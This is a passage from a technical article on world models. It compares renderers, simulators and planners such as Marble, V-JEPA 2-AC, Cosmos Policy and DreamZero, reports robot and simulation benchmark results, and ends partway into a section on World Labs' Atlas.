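Bai tested the programs on four simulated tasks with 50 starting positions each. A planner tried many sequences of actions in the program and carried out the most promising one. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Task | Program alone | Program, best plans checked in MuJoCo | MuJoCo alone | LeWM, a neural latent-state model |
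|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 96 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Reaching with an arm | 72 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Pushing a block | 22 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Moving a cube | 86 | 84 | 94 | 74 |
| Average | 69 | 95 | 97.5 | 85.8 |

The program did worst at pushing, which depends on brief moments of contact. In one episode, it predicted only about 12 per cent of the block's actual movement. Its average error grew from one pixel after one step to ten pixels after eight. Having MuJoCo re-evaluate the best 30 per cent of the plans recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

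The comparison with LeWM is rough because LeWM learned from camera images, while the programs learned from exact positions and also received them during the test. Still, LeWM, whose state is unreadable, pushed the block successfully about four times as often as the readable program. A readable program makes a wrong law of motion easier to find and correct, but the law may still be wrong. Li asks for both readability and faithfulness, and these results show that a system can have much of one without the other.

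### Marble: a generated scene without motion

Marble, World Labs' own entry in this category, generates the scene and leaves the motion to a physics engine. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) announced its general release on 12 November 2025, and since World Labs' *Announcing the World API* (2026) other software has been able to request worlds from it directly. It accepts several kinds of input:

- a text prompt or a single image, from which Marble has to invent everything not mentioned or shown;
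- several images, each assigned to a direction, or a short video of a real place;
- a rough 3D layout, which the user builds from boxes, planes and imported objects in an editor called Chisel and then describes in words.

Chisel comes closest to what an architect needs, because the user sets the sizes and positions and the text determines only the style. Users can also edit a finished world, enlarge part of it or join several worlds.

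Marble stores each world as Gaussian splats, small coloured blobs that are partly transparent. Each has a position, a size, an orientation, a colour and an opacity. To draw a view, a program works out which splats cover each pixel, sorts them by distance and blends them from front to back:

C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ × Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ)

Here C is the colour of the pixel, and cᵢ and αᵢ are the colour and opacity of the i-th nearest splat. If a red splat with opacity 0.6 lies in front of a blue one with opacity 0.5, the pixel gets 0.6 of its colour from the red splat and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from the blue. The remaining 0.2 comes from whatever lies behind them. This arithmetic uses stored data, so a Marble room looks the same whenever a visitor returns to it, unlike the worlds that Genie 3 generates frame by frame. World Labs says an exported world has about two million splats, or 500,000 in a lighter version.

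A splat fades out gradually and has no surface, so a physics engine can't use it to calculate where a wheel meets the floor. Marble therefore also exports a collision mesh of 100,000 to 200,000 triangles. World Labs' *Mesh export* advises against displaying this mesh, because its geometry is simplified for physics. As a rough estimate, 150,000 triangles spread evenly over 120 square metres of walls, floor and furniture would each have sides of about 4 centimetres. A mesh this coarse is good enough for simulating a robot driving around a room, but not one gripping the handle of a cup.

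World Labs' *Generating the World Layer* (2025) describes how a room gets from a photograph into a robot simulator. The company worked on this with Lightwheel, which makes simulation software and objects for testing robots:

1. Someone photographs the room with a consumer 360-degree camera.
2. Marble turns the picture into a world of Gaussian splats.
3. NVIDIA's Omniverse NuRec converts the exported splats into USD, a standard file format for 3D scenes.
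4. Isaac Sim loads the converted scene.
5. Lightwheel adds objects with realistic physical properties, as well as robots, sensors, tasks and the code that scores the robot's performance.

World Labs reports that this cuts the time to create an environment from weeks to minutes. The result is a "digital cousin", a plausible room of the same general kind rather than an exact copy. A cousin may be enough for testing a robot in many different kitchens, but an engineer checking whether a machine will fit through a particular door needs an exact copy.

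In this process, Isaac Sim computes all the motion. Marble has no learned model of how things move, and its export formats contain shapes and colours but no masses, friction coefficients or joints. A drawer in a generated kitchen therefore can't open until someone replaces it with one that does. The Shanghai team also warns against mistaking Marble's collision meshes for a complete learned model of physical dynamics. Marble can add drifting smoke or flowing water to a video of a world, but this motion exists only in the video. World Labs left interaction with the generated worlds to future models. Marble meets Li's definition of a simulator because the definition uses "or", but her demands use "and", and by that standard Marble supplies only the geometry for a simulator. This difference helps explain why other writers label it differently.

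The company has since begun to work on motion. In its September 2026 announcement of Atlas, World Labs reported that the model needs only a few casual recordings to help build simulations of rigid, jointed and soft objects that move and interact. Users can then vary the objects, their positions and the robot's movements. World Labs has not explained how much of the motion Atlas predicts and how much an engine computes. World Labs also bought a company called SceniX and links the acquisition to simulation for robotics (World Labs, 2026).

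### Eight capabilities of traditional simulators

Wang and colleagues made Li's demands more exact by deriving eight capabilities from what existing physics engines, game engines and training environments for learning agents can do. The last column of the table shows how many of the 200 papers in their survey had each capability as a main contribution.

| Capability | What a traditional simulator offers | Share of papers (per cent) |
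|---|---|---|
| Asset construction | Objects that users can select, edit and replace one by one | 19 |
| Physics engine | Motion computed from equations | 17 |
| Interaction | Agents can act on any part of the world at any moment | 40 |
| Controllability | Exact settings without ambiguity | 62.5 |
| Stability | The same inputs produce the same run | 40 |
| State feedback | Readable positions, sensor data, rewards and physical properties | 22.5 |
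| Diversity | Controlled variation of scenes | 23 |
| Evaluation metrics | True values against which to check results | 25.5 |

They also give a formal definition of a rigorous simulator:

T: S × A → Π(S × F)

The simulator takes a state in S and an action in A and produces a probability distribution, Π, over the next state together with structured feedback F. This extends the POMDP's transition model by also reporting what happened. Wang and colleagues set four conditions: the physics must be consistent and verifiable, the world must not drift over time, runs must be reproducible, and an agent must be able to act, observe and act again.

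The systems in the survey fall furthest short on state feedback. Of the 163 papers that present a working system, 87 describe one that responds to repeated actions, and 65 describe one that reports the position or pose of the camera, vehicle or robot. Only 45 of the systems output sensor data such as depth, and 20 give a reward or a similar signal. The six mentioned in the previous section are the only ones that output a readable state for other objects, or their physical properties.

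For physics, the survey cites What-If World, a benchmark of 319 pairs of scenes that differ in one physical variable. It tests whether the generated outcome changes as it should while the rest stays the same. None of the nine models tested scored above 52 per cent. Scores averaged 40.4 per cent when the change was easy to see, such as a new colour or size, and 14.2 per cent when the mass changed. This is a serious weakness in a simulator, because mass strongly affects what happens next but can't be seen in a still picture.

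Wang and colleagues conclude that generative world models can stand in for simulators under restricted conditions but remain "a critical step away" from being simulators in the strict sense. Their criteria somewhat favour traditional simulators, which have all eight capabilities by construction. The eight do not include realistic appearance or the ability to produce a new environment without weeks of modelling. Those are the main reasons for using a model like Marble, and they explain why developers combine generated scenes with conventional engines.

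### What makes simulators hard to generate

Li names several obstacles, though she gives no figures beyond "orders of magnitude". One is that recordings of 3D shapes with their materials and physical properties are far scarcer than the internet video that renderers learn from. Robotics has a similar imbalance. V-JEPA 2, for example, was trained on more than a million hours of internet video but only 62 hours of robot data.

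One way around the shortage is to use an existing model to supply the missing labels. GEM-4D, another system in the survey, uses a network that already estimates geometry to train a video generator to predict where each point in a scene will move next. Wang and colleagues report that this raised a robot's success rate on real tasks from 61 to 81 per cent. These labels describe shape and movement but not mass or friction, which a program has to infer from how objects behave, as PIN-WM does.

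Generated shapes can also look right but be unusable. Li mentions surfaces that intersect themselves. An engine often calculates an object's mass from the volume its surface encloses, and a surface that passes through itself may not enclose a well-defined volume. If two separate objects overlap at the start, the engine immediately pushes them apart and may send them flying. World Labs tells Marble's users to expect holes, uneven geometry and floating surfaces even in its high-quality meshes, mostly around thin, transparent or reflective objects and in areas that the input images covered poorly.

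Scale is harder to check by eye. A photograph of a doll's house can look like one of a real house, so a single picture doesn't show how large anything is. But gravity stays the same at any scale. A cup takes 0.39 seconds to fall from a table 75 centimetres high. If the generated room is twice the proper size, the table is 1.5 metres high and the fall takes 0.55 seconds. The cup would also weigh eight times as much at the same density. A robot that practised in this room would learn the wrong timing and grip.

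Even when a simulation's geometry is correct, objects can behave differently in it than in reality, a difference called the sim-to-real gap. In the earlier calculation, a cup slides safely at a friction coefficient of 0.42 but tips over at 0.44, and people rarely know the friction of a kitchen table that precisely.

The last obstacle is the amount of computation needed to simulate different materials together. A rigid cup needs three numbers for its position and three for its orientation, however detailed its shape. A cloth modelled as 10,000 connected points needs 30,000 numbers for position alone, and water in a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells needs several million to describe its flow. The materials also affect one another. When a wet cloth drags a cup along, the engine has to find forces that are consistent for all three at once, and the material that needs the shortest time steps can slow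 the whole calculation. Li estimates that such combined simulation takes orders of magnitude more computation than simulating a single kind of material.

RealWonder, a system in the survey, avoids some of this computation. A physics engine computes a rough version of the motion, and a diffusion model turns it into realistic video in only four denoising steps. Demonstrations include rigid bodies, fluids and granular materials such as sand. The diffusion model adds detail only to the images, so an engineer who wanted to know how hard the water presses on a wall would still have to rely on the rough calculation.

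## Planners: models that output actions

World Labs uses the term "planner" for a system that takes an observation and a goal, and outputs what the agent should do next. A simulator can compute where a cup will go if a robot pushes it, but a planner decides whether to push. The essay lists three families of systems that attempt this. Vision-language-action models map camera images and an instruction directly to movements, model-based systems compare the predicted results of several possible actions, and world action models predict the future and the action together.

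Li describes a planner as "in many ways, the inverse of the renderer". An interactive renderer takes actions and produces observations, whereas a planner takes observations and produces actions. They are not inverses in the mathematical sense, however. Undoing a renderer would mean taking two successive images, o and o′, and working out which action a led from one to the other:

P(a | o, o′) ∝ P(o′ | o, a) × P(a | o)

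A renderer supplies the first factor on the right, and the second is how common the action is in that situation. An inverse dynamics model is a network that estimates the left-hand side. DreamGen used one to recover motor commands from generated videos.

A planner has a goal in place of the second image, because the future hasn't happened yet. A goal such as "clear the table" fits many final images, each reachable by many routes, so the planner also has to choose which future to aim for.

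### From images and words to movements

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, usually starts as a network that has learned from images and text on the web to answer questions about pictures. Developers then teach it to control a robot:

1. People operate a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the commands and a description of each task.
2. The network receives the images and the description, and training adjusts it until its output resembles the commands that the person gave.
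3. In use, the network receives the robot's current images and a user's instruction, and outputs a chunk of commands, often covering a second or two.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new images and repeats the process.

The network thus learns to sample from

π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ | oₜ, c)

where c is the instruction and h sets the length of the chunk. The training error measures how well the network imitates the person and contains no term for what happened after the movement.

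*VLA-GAUGE* (2026), a study of how well VLAs cope with new conditions, groups VLAs by the form of their output. Discrete models split the range of each command into small intervals and treat each interval as a word, so a language model can predict the next movement as it would the next word. If a sideways movement can range from −5 to 5 centimetres and the model has 256 words for it, each word covers about 0.4 millimetres. Continuous models output the numbers directly, and hybrid models combine the two methods.

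Continuous output can go wrong when there are several good options. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford, reports that a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT reached for the gap between two sweets instead of for either one. The paper suggests that the cause may be the model's training error, which is the absolute distance from the demonstrated movement. If half of the demonstrations go left and half go right, every point between the two sweets has the same average error, so training does not favour either sweet over the gap. Models such as π0, from Physical Intelligence, start from random noise and remove it in small steps, as video generators do, which leads to one of the options.

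VLAs are good at applying knowledge from the web. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) points out that a VLA can move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift because it recognises her from web images and has learned from robot data how to move a can. But it cannot untie a shoelace if the robot data doesn't include that skill.

### Searching through imagined actions

A model-based planner predicts what several possible actions would do and chooses between them. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot model from the previous section, does this in latent space. Its encoder, trained on internet video, turns each camera frame into about 360,000 numbers. Meta's researchers then kept the encoder unchanged and trained a second network on recordings of a robot arm. This network receives the encoded frame, the position of the robot's hand and an action, and predicts the encoding of the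 next frame. An action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

The user specifies the goal as a photograph of the desired result. The planner looks for the actions that bring the predicted encoding closest to the encoding z_g of that photograph:

E(a₁, …, a_T) = | P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g |

P is the prediction after T actions, s the hand's current position and z the encoding of the current frame. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. To find a low value of E, the planner uses a procedure called the cross-entropy method:

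1. It draws many random action sequences from a bell curve for each number.
2. It predicts the result of every sequence and computes E.
3. It keeps the best few sequences and moves the bell curves to their average, with a width that matches their spread.
4. It repeats these steps several times and takes the final average as its plan.
5. The robot carries out only the first action, takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

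Suppose the hand has to move 5 centimetres to the right, and the planner draws movements of −6, −1, 2, 4 and 7. The best two are 4 and 7, so the next round draws from a curve centred on 5.5 with a spread of 1.5. After a few rounds, the centre is close to 5.

V-JEPA 2-AC needs 16 seconds per action, during which it tries 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, at about 2 milliseconds per candidate. A version of NVIDIA's Cosmos video generator needed about 300 milliseconds per candidate on the same graphics card. With Cosmos, picking up an object and putting it down would have taken more than an hour.

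*V-JEPA 2* (2025) compares the planner with Octo, an early VLA, on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. Each laboratory ran ten trials per task. The table shows average success rates as percentages.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the hand to a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasping a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasping a box | 0 | 25 |
| Moving while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
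| Moving while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Picking up and placing a cup | 15 | 80 |
| Picking up and placing a box | 10 | 65 |

These are good results for a model trained without data from either laboratory, but the researchers did part of the planning. For pick-and-place tasks, they gave the robot two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and switched between goals after a fixed number of steps. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked.

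*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) shows why the intermediate photographs matter a great deal. It measures how far away a goal can be before such a planner stops ranking good actions above bad ones. When models of this kind predicted five steps ahead, they reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones only if the target lay within five to ten steps, but the simulated tasks took 16 to 53 steps. On recordings from a different real robot, the released V-JEPA 2-AC favoured the recorded actions when the target was one step ahead but was close to chance at ten.

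This problem remained even when Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, whose predictions were perfect. With predictions five steps ahead, success fell from 92 per cent for targets five steps away to 41 per cent for targets twenty steps away. The learned model's success rate at twenty steps was 40 per cent. The problem was that actions were scored by how close they brought the robot to the goal. A gripper may first have to move away from an object to get into position, and a score computed after only a few steps penalises this detour. For distant goals, predicting all the way to the goal raised success to 47 per cent, from 30 per cent with short predictions and regular replanning. Using nearby intermediate goals taken from an expert raised it to 76 per cent.

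A VLA can also narrow the search. When a VLA proposed eight actions and the world model chose among them, the success rate across 16 tasks rose from 65 to 77 per cent.

### Predicting the future and the action together

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that world action models (WAMs) usually start from a video generator, whereas VLAs start from a model of images and language. WAM developers hope that a network that has learned how scenes change will need less robot data to learn how to act in them.

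Cosmos Policy turns a video generator into a planner without adding any new parts to the network. The generator normally removes noise from a sequence of compressed frames. The researchers put other information into some of the frames, so that the sequence contains, in order:

1. the robot's current pose and camera images;
2. the next chunk of actions;
3. the pose and images expected after those actions;
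4. the value of that future, meaning how likely it is to end in success.

What the network learns depends on which frames the researchers fill in and which they cover with noise. If they supply only the present, it learns to choose actions. If they also supply the actions, it learns to predict what follows. If they supply everything but the value, it learns to estimate how good the outcome is. The same network can therefore propose an action, predict the result and score that result.

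In direct use, the robot carries out the proposed actions. On a real two-armed ALOHA robot, this gave an average completion score of 93.6 per cent over 101 trials of four tasks, including folding a shirt and putting sweets into a zip bag. This was the highest score of the systems tested, although some trials repeated conditions from training.

Cosmos Policy can also plan by generating several proposals and choosing the one with the best predicted future. For each proposal, it predicts the future three times, scores each prediction five times and combines the 15 scores. This worked only after further training on 648 recorded attempts, including failures. The original network had been trained on people's successful attempts, so it could not predict, for example, that the robot would lose its grip on the bag's slider. Planning raised the score on difficult versions of the two hardest tasks by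 12.5 points. Scoring actions directly, without first predicting the future, helped less. But each plan took about five seconds and covered only two seconds of movement, which is too slow for tasks with objects that move by themselves.

DreamZero, a WAM that Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA presented in February 2026, has 14 billion adjustable parameters and generates video and actions together. The task splits into two factors:

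P(o′, a | o, c) = P(o′ | o, c) × P(a | o, o′)

Here o stands for the images so far, o′ for the future images and c for the instruction. The first factor generates a video of the task going well, and the second is an inverse dynamics model. DreamZero therefore generates the second image that an inverse dynamics model needs and a planner lacks. It follows only one generated future, whereas Cosmos Policy can compare several.

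At first, generating each chunk of video took 5.7 seconds. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 0.15 seconds by cutting the number of denoising steps and using faster hardware and software. Each chunk lasts 1.6 seconds, so the robot can keep moving while the network computes the next one. After each chunk, real camera frames replace the generated ones, so errors don't build up as they do in an interactive renderer. Most of DreamZero's failures began in the video. For example, if the video showed the hand closing beside the cup, the robot made the same mistake.

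### Policies and world models

Both WAMs output a prediction as well as an action, but an ordinary VLA outputs only an action. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a system a policy, a rule that assigns actions to observations. *Cosmos Policy* defines a policy as a mapping from a state to actions, and a world model as a mapping from a state and an action to the next state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, by the Shanghai team, would reserve "world model" for systems that represent the state internally, model how it changes and make testable predictions. LeCun's definition also requires prediction. The objection that a policy is not a world model is especially strong against Li because her essay traces the term to the POMDP tradition, which separates the policy from the model.

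Li sorts systems by their output, which explains why a VLA is a planner but not why a planner is a world model. A thermostat also takes an observation and a goal and outputs an action, but nobody would call it a world model.

A better reply is that choosing well requires knowing the consequences of actions, even if the system never outputs them. In the first section's example, a robot pushed a cup, which stayed upright with probability 0.70. If the robot could not look, a grasp from the top worked 66 per cent of the time. Suppose the robot is offered a low grasp that works 65 per cent of the time, and later one that works 67 per cent of the time. If it correctly refuses the first and accepts the second, it is acting as if the cup stands with a probability between 0.69 and 0.71. With enough choices like these, an observer could recover the simulator's output from the planner's behaviour. So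 a planner that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must contain something equivalent to a predictive model.

On this argument, whether a VLA counts as a world model depends on how widely it succeeds, and some well-known VLAs did badly in a direct test. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the instruction in a simulated task from "pick up the alphabet soup" to a request for the tomato sauce. After changes of this kind, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry on with the original task. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction as with one. These models had memorised what to do in a particular scene, which requires very little knowledge of the consequences of actions.

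Other evidence supports the same conclusion less directly. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found more information about the future in the internal activations of WAMs than in those of VLAs, but this result is correlational and comes only from simulation. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) reports that VLAs improved consistently when they also had to predict future images or image features. The extra task should have added little if imitation alone had already taught them the effects of their actions. Many VLAs are therefore planners in Li's sense but not world models in the usual sense, while V-JEPA 2-AC and the two WAMs are both.

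### Robots in unfamiliar surroundings

Li calls VLAs, model-based systems and WAMs "attempts at planners". They try to decide "what a robot should do in an unstructured world", meaning one that nobody has arranged for the robot. She writes that, as of June 2026, no robot demonstration from the previous two years had been validated "at the complexity, variability, or duration that real-world deployment demands".

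The DreamZero experiments are among the more demanding tests of variability. NVIDIA's researchers collected about 500 hours of demonstrations in 22 places, including homes, restaurants, supermarkets and offices. They then tested the robots in a different area, with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. On ten kinds of task from the training data, DreamZero completed 62.2 per cent of the steps on average over 80 trials, against 27.4 per cent for the best VLA. On ten new kinds of task, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it completed 39.5 per cent over another 80 trials, against 16.3 per cent.

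These figures include partial credit for unfinished tasks. On a different robot arm, with 20 new tasks and two trials of each, DreamZero completed 49 per cent of the steps but finished the whole task in 9 of 40 trials. Two VLAs did so in 5 and 3 trials. With so few trials, DreamZero's lead over the better VLA could be luck.

Robots do better on tasks they have seen demonstrated. *WLA³* (2026) tested a humanoid on six such tasks while changing the placement of objects, the lighting and the background. The robot succeeded 81.9 per cent of the time, 15.7 percentage points more than π0.5, the successor to π0. Demonstrations from many places also help. Ye and colleagues note that VLAs have learned to work in new environments, but only on particular tasks, after people collected demonstrations in hundreds of environments.

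None of these tests comes close to the duration Li has in mind. A household robot that did 20 independent chores a day with a success rate of 81.9 per cent would get through a day without a failure about once in 54 days. Even at 95 per cent, it would manage only about one day in three. Small trials can't establish much higher reliability either. A robot that succeeded in all of 80 trials could still have a true failure rate of more than 3 per cent.

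### Small changes to a familiar test

In simulation, researchers can run thousands of trials and change one thing at a time. The original version of LIBERO, a popular test in which a simulated arm handles household objects, has become too easy for the best planners. Fei and colleagues turned it into LIBERO-Plus, which has 10,030 variants that move the camera, start the arm in a different pose, reword the instruction, or change the lighting, background, image quality or object layout.

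The table gives success rates in per cent for three VLAs and one WAM. The LIBERO-Plus figures come from Fei and colleagues for OpenVLA-OFT and π0, from *Faster-WAM* (2026) for π0.5, and from *ResWAM* (2026) for Cosmos Policy. The original scores for π0.5 and Cosmos Policy come from the *Cosmos Policy* paper.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy (WAM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original test) | 97.1 | 94.2 | 96.9 | 98.5 |
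| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 | 75.4 | 69.7 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2 | 6.6 | 77.5 | 42.4 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 85.6 | 86.3 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 96.9 | 90.9 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 77.5 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 89.7 | 75.6 |
| Layout of objects | 77.1 | 70.4 | 85.7 | 65.2 |

These systems' original scores are nearly the same, but they differ by 70 points when the starting pose changes. The older VLAs' scores fell most when the geometry of the scene changed. Fei and colleagues found that several models could ignore additional objects but failed once the target itself had moved, apparently because they had learned where it usually stood. The good scores for reworded instructions are also less impressive than they look, because rewording doesn't affect a model that ignores its instructions.

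Newer planners' success rates fall less than π0's did when the test changes slightly. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reported a WAM that scored 98.2 per cent on the original LIBERO test and averaged 87.8 per cent on LIBERO-Plus. A VLA in *RoboSeed* (2026) fell from 96.75 to 80.03 per cent. But even the ΔWAM model fails nearly seven times as often on LIBERO-Plus as on the original test.

In all these tests, the scene stays fixed once it has been altered, but in a real kitchen somebody may move the cup while the robot is reaching for it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 planners on 8,000 such cases in *LIBERO-MAX*. They ran each case twice, with identical actions until the gripper came close to an object. In one run nothing changed at that point, and in the other the object or its destination moved, the camera shifted, an obstacle appeared, or there was a similar change. Since the two runs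 were identical until then, the difference in success measures the effect of the change.

Every planner did worse, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The best, a VLA called MolmoAct2, fell from 80.3 to 66.9 per cent, π0.5 from 79.7 to 65.7, and Cosmos Policy from 77.4 to 59.3. Many planners finish the current chunk of movements before they take in a new image, so some of the loss could come from acting on old information. But a gap remained however often the planners received new images. WAMs were not consistently better or worse than VLAs, so predicting the future had not yet made robots reliably better at handling surprises.

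LIBERO is a simulation, and most of these planners learned from a few dozen demonstrations per task, so the percentages don't apply to robots that companies train at much greater expense. They show that a near-perfect score on a fixed test is poor evidence of success elsewhere. Together with the trials on real robots, they support Li's judgement for machines that handle objects.

### Driverless cars

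Driverless cars are the clearest example of planners in use outside the laboratory. They take camera and sensor readings and a destination, and output steering, acceleration and braking. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford policy brief that Li co-wrote a month after her essay, calls planners the least mature of the three kinds but says some autonomous vehicles and warehouse robots work reliably "within bounded domains".

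Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has reported that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The company did the analysis itself, but it drew on many millions of miles of driving, which is far more evidence than the 80 trials of a typical robot experiment. Within their operating limits, these planners have handled varied real-world conditions over a long period.

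A driverless taxi serves only the areas its operator has chosen, so its record there doesn't show how it would do elsewhere. The Stanford brief calls extending such abilities to unstructured, changing environments an unsolved challenge. A count of injury crashes also doesn't show whether a car can interpret unusual situations, since a car that fails to interpret one and stops may hurt nobody.

Success on the road is also weak evidence that a planner will work in a kitchen. Roads have lanes, signs and rules that people designed to make traffic predictable, and a car can often deal with uncertainty by slowing down or stopping. Above all, a household robot has to touch objects constantly, which a car avoids, and small errors in a planner's predictions do the most harm during contact.

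## Where current systems fit, and where classifiers disagree

Driverless taxis and robot arms are easy to classify as planners because they output movement. Many other systems are harder to classify. World Labs names few products in its essay, and none of them are planners.

Other writers have since applied Li's division more widely. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, by a Shanghai AI Laboratory team, classifies the most systems, and the Stanford brief by Zhang and colleagues adds commercial examples. *Einstein World Models* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) adapts the three kinds to tools that a language model could call while it reasons.

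| System | Kind | Who placed it there | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | Renderer | Shanghai team | Outputs plausible video, with no state that a program could query |
| RTFM | Renderer | World Labs | Generates frames as the user moves the camera |
| HY-World 2.0 (Tencent) | Renderer | Zhang and colleagues | Produces explorable scenes from text or images |
| Genie 3 | Renderer | World Labs | Outputs frames for human eyes |
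| Genie-style systems | Simulator | Nwadike and colleagues | The user can intervene and see what follows |
| Marble | Simulator; renderer; both | World Labs; Zhang and colleagues; Shanghai team | Outputs splats to look at and meshes for a physics engine |
| Atlas | Simulator that also renders | World Labs | Models a space and how it changes |
| Omniverse | Simulator | World Labs; Zhang and colleagues | Runs conventional models of factories and cities |
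| GraphCast | Simulator | Shanghai team | Steps atmospheric variables forward in time |
| Dreamer | Simulator with a trained controller | Shanghai team | Predicts latent states and learns behaviour from them |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Simulator extended to planning | Shanghai team | Compares predicted results with a goal image |
| π0.5 and other VLAs | Planner | World Labs | Turn images and an instruction into movements |
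| DreamZero and other WAMs | Planner; planner and simulator | World Labs; Shanghai team | Predict the future and the action together |
| Cosmos 3 | All three | Shanghai team | Changes its output with its settings |

There is little dispute over how to classify plain video generators, hand-built simulation and VLAs. *VisualPatchWorld*, for example, also treats hand-built physics engines as the closest approximation to an ideal simulator. The disputes are about systems that have one property of a simulator but lack another, and systems that can produce several kinds of output.

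### Marble and Genie 3

Li's essay calls Marble "our first move into this territory", meaning simulation. The Stanford brief she co-wrote, which appeared the following month, gives Marble as an example of a renderer. The Shanghai team describes it as a bridge between renderers and simulators. All three describe the same product, so the disagreement must come from the definitions.

The brief includes "interactive views" among a renderer's outputs and requires a simulator to provide environments that behave according to physics. A Marble world can be explored, but nothing happens in it by itself, so by these definitions it is a renderer's output. The brief also lists architectural visualisation as a use for renderers, whereas the essay names architects among the users of simulators. Both can be right about the same Marble scene, because an architect showing a client what a room would feel like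 needs only the splats, while one checking whether a hospital bed fits through the door needs reliable geometry. The Shanghai team's label is the most accurate of the three because it classifies each output separately, with the splats used for rendering and the collision meshes for a physics engine.

Genie 3 generates worlds that respond to actions, but it outputs only frames, so Li calls it a renderer. Nwadike and colleagues propose that a language model answering a question about the physical world should be able to request a short video of the situation, inspect it and continue reasoning. For this purpose, they instead define a simulator as a tool that lets the language model intervene in a scene and observe what follows. Genie-style systems meet this definition even though they return only frames.

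In POMDP terms, Genie 3 must combine the transition model with the observation model to turn an action into an image. Li classifies it by its output, and Nwadike and colleagues by what a user can put in. Neither test alone separates all the cases. RTFM also responds to its user, but the user can move only the camera. *Physical AI* (2026), the Shanghai team's later monograph on AI for the physical world, distinguishes controlling a camera from predicting how an object responds to force. An interactive system may be able to do only the first.

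Nwadike and colleagues go further and suggest that repeated calls to an ordinary renderer could serve as a simulator. The language model would process one clip, change a condition in the prompt and call the renderer again. This would turn almost any video generator into a simulator, but comparing two clips is informative only if everything else stays the same. In the What-If World tests, where one physical variable changed between two scenes, no model did this in much more than half of the cases. An interactive world has an advantage here because the intervention happens in a scene that already exists.

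Hawke, of the world-model company Odyssey, had drawn the lines almost the other way round three months before Li's essay. He divides the field into four:

- world models, which learn how the world evolves, such as Genie and Odyssey's own systems;
- spatial intelligence, which learns how the world appears, such as the work of World Labs;
- behaviour models, which learn how to act, such as Wayve's driving software and the robot models of Physical Intelligence;
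- proxy world models, meaning language models that have picked up an abstraction of the world from text.

Hawke's third group corresponds to Li's planners, although he doesn't count them as world models proper. His first two groups reverse her order of importance. Hawke mainly requires a model to predict change in response to an action, and he says spatial intelligence models don't do this. Li mainly requires a simulator to output a faithful state that programs can use, which Genie doesn't do. Each scheme puts its author's company in the more important category and a competitor in the less important one, though Li also classes her own company's RTFM as a renderer. Both requirements are reasonable. A conventional physics engine has both motion and geometry that programs can read, whereas Marble has only the geometry and Genie 3 has only the motion.

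### Cosmos 3: the kind depends on the settings

NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models that process text, images, video, sound and actions in one network. As in Cosmos Policy, the task depends on which parts of the data enter the network clean and which enter as noise for it to remove, but Cosmos 3 covers a wider range of tasks.

In the table, o stands for the images so far, o′ for later images, a for actions and c for a text instruction.

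| Setting | Clean input | Generated output | Distribution | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to video | Text | Video | P(o′ given c) | Renderer |
| Forward dynamics | Images so far, actions | Later images | P(o′ given o, a) | Disputed |
| Inverse dynamics | Images before and after | Actions | P(a given o, o′) | None of the three |
| Policy | Images so far, instruction | Actions and later images | P(o′, a given o, c) | Planner |

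The Shanghai team says the forward-dynamics setting performs a simulator's function. But it outputs video and no explicit state, so under Li's definition it is a renderer that responds to actions, like Genie 3. The inverse-dynamics setting outputs actions, but these explain a change that has already happened, and the setting lacks the goal that Li's planner needs. Cosmos 3 can also answer questions about images in words, another output that Li's division doesn't cover.

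The forward-dynamics setting also covers more than one ability. NVIDIA converts the actions of cars, cameras, robots and human hands into a common format that combines viewpoint movement, hand or gripper movement, and grip state. A camera's actions include only viewpoint movement, so the network predicts a new view, much as RTFM does. For a robot, the network has to predict what happens to the objects that the gripper touches.

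The network is flexible, but one set of trained weights may not do every job equally well. *Cosmos 3* reports that its smaller released model, Nano, scored 39.7 as a robot policy, compared with 28.1 for π0.5. At predicting video from robot actions, Nano scored 25.5 and the larger Super model 26.0, compared with 23.0 for Ctrl-World, a more specialised system. NVIDIA obtained all these Cosmos scores after further training for each task, and it released the robot policy as a separate model. A user who switches Cosmos 3 from renderer to planner may therefore need a different version. The Shanghai team concludes that a kind should describe a particular configuration, since one model name can cover several.

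### Atlas: images and geometry from one network

World Labs announced Atlas on 1 September 2026, three months after the essay. It generates images, video and depth maps, which record how far each point is from the camera. According to World Labs, Atlas's four native data types are text, images, camera poses and depth maps, and it handles video as a series of images.

Atlas arranges these as a sequence and generates one element at a time, as a language model does with words. To produce a new view of a house, it works as follows:

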